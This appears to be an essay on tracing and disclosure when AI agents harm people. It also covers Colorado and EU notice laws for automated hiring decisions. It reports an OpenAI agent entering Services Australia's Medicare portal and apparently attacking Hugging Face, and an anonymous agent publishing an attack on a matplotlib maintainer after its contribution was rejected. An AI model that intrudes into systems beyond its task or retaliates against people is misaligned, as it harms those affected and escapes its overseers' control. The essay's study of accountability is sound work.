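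On Christmas Day, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was writing to thank programmers for their work. Its log, which Willison quotes, shows it preparing a message to Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent planned to check that its count of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. It used the ordinary Gmail interface, as a person would, so Pike had to rely on the email's text to know that an AI had sent it. The email named the model and the project and included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system.

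Pike complained angrily on social media, and the organisers soon told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. He knew that an AI had written to him and whose it was, and the people responsible could change its instructions the same day.

Pike is also famous, and his post spread widely. The organisers had publicly described the faulty autumn emails in November, yet the agents could still write to strangers at Christmas. It isn't clear whether the autumn emails all carried the same notice, or whether any charity or journalist complained. A charity could not have learned from a notice which claims were false, although its staff might have checked them after reading it.

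### An agent whose owner stayed anonymous

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project accepted contributions only from people, according to a press report listed in the AI Incident Database. The agent behind the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then went through his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness.

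Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the proposed code was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw. But OpenClaw is free software that people use to run their own agents, so recognising it did not identify the owner.

At first nobody claimed the agent, and it stayed active on GitHub, The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, he called the affair a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to free software without human help. He claimed he had neither ordered the article nor read it before the agent published it, and he apologised.

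Shambaugh therefore received an apology from someone he could not name or sue. He could still complain to GitHub, whose terms allow automated accounts but make the person who registers one responsible for it. The terms also require a valid email address, so GitHub might have been able to reach the operator when Shambaugh couldn't. Shambaugh wrote about the affair on his blog, and the press took it up. That publicity may have brought the operator forward, although the operator did not have to respond.

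It was not even certain that an AI did this. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had been posing as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An operator who wrote an attack himself could blame his agent for it, and an anonymous operator is hard to question. Shambaugh would have had a grievance either way, but GitHub would need to know if the agent or its operator wrote the attack to decide whether to restrict agents or ban one user.

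### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent opened public and non-public files on that website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

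| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the agent opened the files |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |
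| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security problems. In it, the company identified itself, admitted that one of its models had gained access, and offered evidence and a briefing. OpenAI had found no sign that the model had seen patients' records. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, when they made their daily check of the inbox.

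Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The Deputy Prime Minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company gave formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

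Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the intrusion and that Albanese said investigators would ask why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The agency could not have complained before 10 September because it did not know about the intrusion.

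| Person or body affected | Knew something had happened? | Knew an AI did it? | Knew whose AI it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Pike | Yes | Yes, from the email | Yes, from the email |
| Scott Shambaugh | Yes | Yes, very probably | No, even after the operator's apology |
| Services Australia | Not until OpenAI's email | Not until OpenAI's email | Not until OpenAI's email |

A label reading "written by AI" would have been almost no use to Shambaugh, because he had already worked that out. He needed the name of the operator or of someone who could reach the operator. Services Australia needed someone to tell it about the incident, and because OpenAI was the one that did, the agency learned all three facts at once.

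### What an agent identifier would carry

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, an identifier that leads to information about that instance. They observed that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that people may not know whom to ask to shut down a faulty system. Aircraft have a similar identifier, a registration mark that leads to records about that particular aircraft.

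Suppose a company called Acme offers an agent that books appointments, and a customer named Ben uses it to contact a dental surgery. When Ben starts the task, Acme issues an identifier and links it in its records to the model and version, the model's developer, the time, Ben's account and an address for complaints. The agent's message to the surgery includes only the identifier and Acme's name.

The receptionist can look up the identifier on a public page, which lists the complaints address and the name of the model but not Ben's name. If the agent books 40 appointments by mistake, she sends the identifier to Acme, which can find the task, stop it and contact Ben. If Acme refuses to help, a court could order it to reveal who he is. Car number plates work similarly, because any witness can write one down but only certain bodies may look up the owner.

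A dishonest sender could copy Acme's identifier into its own message, so Acme also needs to sign its agents' messages digitally. Acme creates each signature with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. If a message carries Acme's identifier but no valid signature, either it did not come from Acme or someone altered it on the way.

Other bodies could issue the identifiers instead. A website such as GitHub could issue one when somebody registers an automated account, and keep the operator's contact details itself. A public registry could cover many companies, which would help a recipient who has never heard of Acme, but someone would have to pay for the registry and check what companies enter in it. In each arrangement, the issuer also has to respond when a stranger reports a problem, because an identifier is of little use if nobody reads the reports.

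### When the operator leaves the identifier out

If an AI agent's message lacks an identifier, the recipient can't tell that one is missing, because messages from people don't carry one either. A website could refuse all visitors without identifiers, but that would also turn away people unless they proved they were human. The operators whose agents cause the most trouble are probably also the most likely to leave identifiers out.

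In an invented example, 900 out of 1,000 agents carry identifiers. One per cent of those 900 give a stranger a reason to complain, compared with 20 per cent of the other 100. That makes 29 agents, of which only 9 are traceable, so more than two-thirds of the people with a complaint can't trace the agent responsible.

The operator of an OpenClaw agent runs the software himself and could delete the step that adds an identifier. To prevent this, the identifier would have to come from a company whose service he needs. That could be GitHub or, if the agent depends on a commercial model, the model's provider, which has his customer account and usually his payment details. A provider could trace a message to an account if it kept the records, but the recipient would first have to know which provider to ask. An operator who runs a freely available model on his own computer doesn't need a provider.

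A company testing its own agents could add the identifier where their traffic leaves its network, so that the identifier wouldn't depend on the agents' behaviour. If OpenAI had done this in June, Services Australia's records of visits to the website might have contained OpenAI's name. The name alone would probably not have shortened the wait, because nobody at the agency was looking for an intrusion, but it would have helped once somebody started looking.

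Identifiers would have been most useful to an organisation that noticed an attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the agents had carried identifiers they could not remove, Hugging Face might have known immediately whose they were.

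Some operators have good reasons not to reveal their names to everyone. For example, a tenant might use an agent to ask whether a landlord has repaired other people's flats, and she may not want the landlord to know who is asking. Acme's arrangement protects her as long as Acme keeps its records secure and does not hand them over to anyone who complains. But a recipient with a genuine grievance then depends on Acme's judgement.

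### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using information that was public by the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI.

The Index summarises this by saying that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but did not test how the agents behave, so an agent might identify itself even if its developer has not documented this. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Still, without documentation, the recipient of an unexplained message can't look up whether a particular agent could have sent it.

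When a program visits a website, it sends a short text identifying its software, and the visit comes from an internet address. The developers of 7 of the 30 agents publish a stable identifying text and the addresses their agents use, so websites can recognise them. Six agents send text resembling the Chrome browser's and use home or local internet addresses, which makes their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from.

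A website can use ChatGPT Agent's signature to identify it as OpenAI's product, but not to identify the customer using it, though OpenAI could presumably find out. The signature goes to the website's software, so the person whose form the agent has filled in will learn that an agent was involved only if the website passes the information on.

Some developers argue that agents should not have to identify themselves. Perplexity, the developer of the Comet browser agent, says that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user. A human assistant who buys a train ticket for her employer doesn't say that she is an assistant. But a railway can limit what she buys and question her if something goes wrong. This is harder with agents, because a single operator can run thousands of copies at once. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself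 as an agent.

The Index leaves out a large part of the problem. It covers only products that the public can use, so it excludes internal agents such as the one that opened the Medicare files. It also selected agents that can be set up without programming skill, and people who build their own agents may follow none of the practices it records.

### Sales calls and recruiting messages

American law on automated telephone calls already requires callers to say who they are. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling came just after a fake recording of President Biden told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary election.

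Under the FCC's rules, such a call must begin by naming the business or person responsible and must give a telephone number, but it does not have to mention AI. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. The recipient keeps any money awarded, unlike an applicant who reports an employer under New York City's hiring-tool law.

Suppose a roofing company's AI telephones Carla, who never agreed to such calls. It gives the company's name and talks fluently about her gutters. Carla's position is the opposite of Shambaugh's, because she knows which company is calling but not that the caller is an AI. If she thinks she is talking to a person, she won't realise that this law gives her a claim. If the AI also gives a false company name, she knows neither fact, and someone would have to trace the call through the telephone companies that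 carried it.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. That rule would help Carla, but it was still pending in 2025. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, which made the ruling on artificial voices easier to contest. A company could now ask a judge to find that an AI's voice is not "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word suggests otherwise. The Act covers calls that a business makes, so it doesn't protect a customer who calls a company and unknowingly talks to its AI.

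Email has weaker rules. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires a commercial email to include the sender's postal address and a way to refuse further messages, and it bans misleading subject lines. It doesn't require the sender to reveal that an AI wrote the email. Recipients can't sue under it; only regulators and internet providers can enforce it. A message inviting someone to apply for a job may not count as commercial, and an AI Village thank-you letter would not.

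A California law in force since 2019 bans bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence a vote. But it covers bots on public websites and apps, so it may not apply to a private email. Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives European businesses a broader duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

It is much harder to establish how many sales or recruiting messages come from an undisclosed AI. Companies have the tools to send them. In the AI Agent Index, 11 of the 30 agents advertise automation of business work such as sales, support and personnel. Business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. HubSpot's agents need approval by default before they act, but a business can set them to run automatically when, for instance, a new contact appears in its database.

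Companies have a reason to hide that an AI wrote their messages, since disclosure can reduce sales. To count the undisclosed AI messages, an investigator could register as a customer with several hundred companies and keep every message she receives, but she would need the companies' cooperation or a regulator's powers to find out which ones an AI wrote.

### Who tells a victim that has noticed nothing

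Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report its loss. Under European law, it has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. In Australia, an organisation has 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information, and must notify the regulator and the people concerned if serious harm is likely.

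The national audit office, ANAO, counted 89 breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator in 2024–25, up from 50 the year before. An internal audit in 2023 found that the agency was not completing its assessments within 30 days, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Such laws would not have uncovered the Medicare incident, because an organisation can't assess a breach it has not detected. The agency would probably have had no individuals to notify anyway, since the portal held general statistics about medical services, without patients' histories or bank details. If the files had contained patients' records, those patients would have depended on OpenAI telling the agency and the agency telling them. With 83 days for the first step and 30 for the agency's assessment, they could have waited nearly four months.

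The developer of an AI agent can keep a record of the agent's actions and search it later, whereas an ordinary hacker hides what he has done. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by searching what the documents call "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began the search after the attack on Hugging Face came to light, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Services Australia therefore learned of the intrusion into its systems partly because Hugging Face had noticed an attack on its own.

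OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations, Information Age reports. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion into Australian government websites, but outsiders can't easily check that. Google became at least the fourth large developer in 2026 to admit that its model had entered real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The number of admissions can't show whose agents are safest, because it depends on how many incidents occurred, how hard each company searched and how willing it was to disclose what it found.

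OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to notify a victim, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty would help only to the extent that monitoring detects incidents. The table applies a three-day deadline to the Medicare dates, and then again as if OpenAI had discovered the incident on the day it happened.

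| | Days until OpenAI knew | Days until it told the agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 83 |
| Three-day deadline, same monitoring | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| No deadline, immediate detection | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Three-day deadline, immediate detection | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The deadline alone would have saved 26 days, and immediate detection alone would have saved 54. OpenAI may have discovered the incident before 12 August, in which case the deadline would have saved more and immediate detection less. Immediate detection is plausible. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. This allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

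A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident can also give developers a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that keeps few records and never searches them has nothing to report. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do outside the company and letting an independent evaluator search a sample of them. A developer would then risk a penalty for poor monitoring even if it knew of no incident.

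Fear of punishment gives developers another reason to stay quiet. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, and another is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes both. The two can work together if the law protects companies for reporting but still punishes the carelessness that came before the report. However, a company's lawyers may advise silence until they know exactly what the protection covers.

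The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, but Albanese said that companies would have to report. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that could penalise a company for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not said how long companies would have to notify the regulator. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare incident, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

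Kwon promised that OpenAI would now tell those affected even when it didn't fully understand what had happened. Some of these earlier warnings will be mistaken, and an agency that receives many of them may take longer to read the one that matters. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia waited a day and a half even without many such warnings to read. Organisations could reduce the delay by publishing an urgent contact for AI developers, separate from the inbox for tips from the public.

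A duty on developers fits an agent like OpenAI's, which the company ran on its own computers and could have watched continuously. It fits MJ Rathbun badly because the people who wrote OpenClaw don't necessarily see what each copy does. Only the operator, or perhaps the provider of the model he used, could have warned anyone. The operator says he had not read the article before the agent published it and posted a link to it where Shambaugh would see it.

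## The Colorado and European Union notice laws

Employers and landlords have to give applicants their names, whereas the operator of an AI agent can stay anonymous. Lawmakers can therefore make employers and landlords responsible for telling people when software helped to decide about them. Colorado and the European Union have both done this for several kinds of decision, including those about jobs, loans and insurance. Colorado's law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Parts of the EU's AI Act already apply, but the EU has postponed the parts that matter most to a rejected job applicant until December 2027.

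Suppose Ruth applies for an office job in Denver in 2027 and for a similar one in Vienna in 2028. Both employers use software that reads CVs and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Each time, the software misreads her eight years of experience as eight months and gives her a score of 31, and a recruiter who sees the score rejects her.

### How Colorado got a narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The law would have required employers and other deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations about its effect on the industry, and legislators had been working to revise it since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

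xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department filed a complaint too, according to the workplace-compliance company KPA. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had no wish to enforce a law that was about to disappear, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that he confirmed he would not.

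The replacement, SB 26-189, had support from both parties, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a move from regulating high-risk AI to requiring transparency. The new Act drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, which the law firm Davis Polk (2026) counts among the most controversial parts of the old Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still requires explanations, with the stated aim of giving people "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions.

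Colorado now depends more on affected people to find faults. If the software gave applicants over 50 scores that were ten points too low, the 2024 law would have required Ruth's employer to look for that kind of difference before anyone complained. Under the new Act, the employer has to tell applicants about the software, but no applicant could see the difference from her own letter. Discrimination is still illegal, and both the employer and the developer can be held liable for it, but only after somebody discovers it.

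It is hard to say how much protection Colorado gave up. Companies would have written the impact assessments themselves, and New York City's published audits show how much a test can miss when the data are incomplete. The old duties also targeted discrimination, so they might not have caught a program that misread applicants' experience regardless of their age.

### What Ruth learns in Denver

Before using the software, the employer must give Ruth a clear and conspicuous notice that it will do so, with instructions for getting more information. At this stage, a prominent public notice is enough if she can easily reach it from where she applies, for example through a link beside the application form.

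Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must send her a plain description of the decision and of the software's part in it, even if she doesn't ask. The message must also tell her how to correct her data, seek a human review and find out more. If she asks for more, the employer must give her the name and version of the software, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details.

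The Act left the detailed rules to the attorney general's department. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes sample explanations. In one, an employer tells a rejected applicant that an automated system scored her, and that its score counted as much as her interviewers' scores. In another, a landlord demands a larger deposit because software rated a tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord must tell the tenant this rating and that it came from her rental history and credit score.

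A revised draft in October still required employers to disclose scores and the data behind them, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). These disclosures are close to what Kistler and Bhaumik want from Eightfold. Ruth would have reason to suspect an error if she saw a score of 31, and she could identify it from the entry "experience: 8 months".

She could then have the eight months corrected, but not the score of 31, because the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The corrected record helps her only if somebody reconsiders her application, and the employer has to offer a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the rules the state adopted in November, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on the possible harm to her, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether the employer has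 qualified staff. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that an employer must support a refusal with specific evidence. If the employer agrees to a review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider evidence such as the CV itself, and may not simply default to the score.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, lists the deadlines in the adopted rules. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, which must be done without help from AI. If Ruth's explanation arrives on day 30 and she replies at once, the review may end on day 75, and by then somebody else probably has the job. A lender can still make a loan after 75 days, but an employer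 is unlikely to dismiss the person it hired, so the right to human review helps job applicants most when the employer is always recruiting.

The Act helps some people in Ruth's position more than others. If Dana had applied for her car loan in Colorado, the bank could have used one refusal letter to meet both federal and state requirements, but only if it added the details Colorado requires, including the software's role. Health insurers and hospitals usually have to give patients only a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", so Gene Lokken's family would still not have learned about nH Predict from a letter ending his care. The Act covers public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department wrote in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily.

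### How much influence is enough

Ruth's employer owes her all this only if the software "materially influence[d]" its decision. The software's output must have been more than a minimal factor (a "non-de minimis factor") and must have affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants or narrowing the pool. The employer in the New York example, which gave the software a third of the weight, did not have to notify applicants there but would have to in Colorado.

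Even a small weight on the software's score can decide an application. Suppose an employer weights that score at 5 per cent and a recruiter's rating at 95 per cent, and interviews applicants who total at least 65. An applicant with 20 from the software and 67 from the recruiter totals 64.65 and misses the interview. With 80 from the software, she would have totalled 67.65. The software's score clearly affected the outcome, but a lawyer could argue that 5 per cent is minimal, and the Act sets no percentage.

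CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that such a low threshold could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business. California's rules apply from the same day. They cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making, but they generally require a business to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when AI is used in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

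Colorado's adopted rules presume that a score mattered if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that software can count as having mattered if the employer uses it to filter or narrow what the decision-maker looks at. That would cover the New York recruiter who opened only the highest-ranked CVs.

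An employer can tell Ruth only about software it knows its staff are using. Barnes & Thornburg warn that individual recruiters may be using ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot on their own. If one of them pastes 80 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the personnel department may send 70 rejections believing that no AI was involved.

Another difficulty is that the 30 days run from the employer's decision, but many employers never formally reject anyone. The Act doesn't fix the day on which silence becomes a rejection. If the recruiter never opens Ruth's CV, the employer might claim that it made no decision about her until it hired somebody else, or even until it closed the vacancy.

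### Complaining to the attorney general

Ruth can't sue the employer for failing to explain, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act. She can report the employer through the complaints link on his website, which also has his page on the new rules, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If he thinks the employer can fix the violation, he must send it a notice and wait 60 days before going to court. He can skip this step if the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

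Suppose the explanation was due on day 30, Ruth complains on day 40, and the attorney general sends his notice on day 70. The employer has until day 130 to send the letter and may then pay nothing. This arrangement is defensible because the Act applies to small businesses as well as large ones, and a firm that used the wrong template will probably correct it faster if it doesn't have to defend a lawsuit. But an employer that expects a warning before any lawsuit has less reason to get its letters right the first time. The provision allowing this correction period expires in 2030.

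The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the Act in the financial year to June 2027, assuming that the work would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time, or roughly 800 hours a year. That would be enough to look into about 80 complaints if each took ten hours. The department can also use its other consumer-protection staff, but it could hardly inspect many employers on that budget without being prompted.

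If an employer sends neither a notice nor an explanation, Ruth has nothing to report, as New York City's record shows. But Colorado's law has some advantages over New York City's. The presumption gives the attorney general an argument against an employer that says its software didn't count, and employers must keep records for three years to show that they complied. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report to legislators each year how many cases he has brought and how often he has offered time to correct violations.

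### Where the Colorado rules stood in December 2026

The department revised its August draft after more than sixty comments, published the new version on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and adopted the rules on 19 November. They cannot become final until the attorney general issues a formal opinion and 20 days pass after publication.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to follow them. The department had offered instead to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions, which is a reasonable objection, especially as Weiser leaves office in January. He also objected that the department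 had published no estimate of compliance costs.

The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the department to strengthen the rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. The clearest argument for stronger rules is that the legislature had already removed the duties that did not depend on people complaining, so the letters have to be good enough for people to act on.

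xAI's case could still stop the Act. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI may decide not to ask. If it does, employers may spend the first months of 2027 under duties that the state cannot yet enforce.

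### What Ruth learns in Vienna

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Unlike Colorado, the EU also requires the developer to manage the software's risks and test it before selling it, so finding faults depends less on people like Ruth. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. Five provisions concern what an affected person learns and where she can complain.

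| Provision of the AI Act | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | An employer tells workers and their representatives before it uses high-risk AI on them at work | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | A deployer tells people that a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50 | A developer designs its AI so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
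| Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | A deployer explains the AI's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to an affected person who asks | Since 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The last date applies to Article 86, even though the article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those are inside that chapter. Private employers also do not have to follow the high-risk rules for software that was on the market before the rules apply, unless its design has changed significantly since. Ruth's rights in 2028 may therefore depend on when her employer's software last had a major redesign, which she has no way of knowing.

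If a chatbot interviews Ruth, Article 50 entitles her to know that it is a chatbot. That right doesn't cover the program that scores her CV, because she never interacts with it. Article 26(11) requires the employer to inform her about that program, but it doesn't prescribe any wording or deadline. If she is rejected, she can ask under Article 86 what part the software played, provided the decision seriously affected her and she thinks it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer.

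Article 26(7) would apply if Ruth got the job and the employer later used AI to assign her shifts or judge her work. The employer would have to tell the workers' representatives as well as Ruth. A works council hears from many employees and can compare their treatment, so it may notice a pattern that no single worker could.

A rejected rental applicant has a weaker position under EU law than under Colorado's. Colorado's Act covers home leases, so a landlord there must give her a notice and an explanation. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not choosing tenants. It would therefore cover a landlord who relies on a credit score, but perhaps not one whose software predicts noise or damage.

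### Two rulings on credit scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people rights over automated decisions since 2018. Ruth can ask the Vienna employer for a copy of the personal data it holds on her, whether or not a human took part in the decision. The employer normally has a month to answer. The copy should include the eight months, which she can then have corrected. For a misread CV, this may be her most useful right.

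The GDPR adds stronger rights when a decision with serious effects is "based solely" on automated processing. A company may make such decisions only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. It must tell her about the automated decision-making in advance and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. It generally has to let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. Companies can avoid these rules by putting a person between the software and the decision.

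In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would deny making the decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

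The second case began in Vienna, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs her interest against the company's. In Colorado, a company may withhold trade secrets from Ruth as long as it tells her it has done so.

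An explanation of that kind, such as "With eight years of experience, you would have scored 74," would show Ruth both the error and its effect. But a court might not extend the SCHUFA ruling to the developer of her employer's software. SCHUFA keeps its own files on people and sells scores based on them. A developer that only processes CVs on an employer's instructions has fewer duties to applicants under the GDPR, so the outcome may depend on the same facts that Eightfold and its accusers are disputing in California.

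Ruth can complain to two authorities in Austria. The data protection authority must deal with her complaint and tell her within three months about its progress or outcome, and she can take the authority to court if it doesn't. The market surveillance authority must take a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act into account in its work, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a decision on her own case.

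### Being told or having to ask

Employers can easily bury a notice given before an AI system is used. Colorado requires the notice to be prominent, which should rule out a sentence on page 14 of the terms and conditions. A link marked "How we use technology" beside the application form might pass, even though most applicants would ignore it. Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act has no such requirement, although the GDPR requires privacy information to be easy to find and understand.

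A buried notice does more damage in Vienna, because Ruth has to ask for her explanation there. Suppose each employer rejects 1,000 people and only 100 of them see the notice. In Vienna, only those 100 know there is something to ask about, and if one in ten asks, 10 people get an explanation. In Denver, the employer has to send an explanation to all 1,000, and if half of them read it, 500 learn what the software did. These figures are invented and assume both employers obey the law, but the gap would be large with almost any realistic figures.

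Explanations also arrive when people have a reason to read them. Before Ruth applies, she doesn't know whether the software will help or hurt her, and she has no score to dispute yet. After she is rejected, she has a decision to understand and, if the letter is specific, a fact to check.

Still, an explanation can't replace the earlier notice. A blind applicant who learns in advance that software will time her answers can ask for a different test, but she can't undo a test she has already failed. Public notices also help people who aren't applying. The students who searched New York employers' websites could count notices because they were public, whereas only Ruth and the company would see a letter to her. A journalist could use Colorado's public notices to find employers that use scoring software and then look for people they rejected.

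Both kinds of disclosure rely on the company to reveal something that may make it lose money or customers. A company that expects an honest letter to cause trouble can write a vague one. Colorado's August draft rejected "internal standards or policies" as a reason, as federal law does for lenders, but it accepted "credit score and length of employment", which could apply to thousands of people. I think the duty to disclose the score and the data behind it will matter more than the duty to give reasons, because a number is harder to make vague.

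### A recruiter who approves every recommendation

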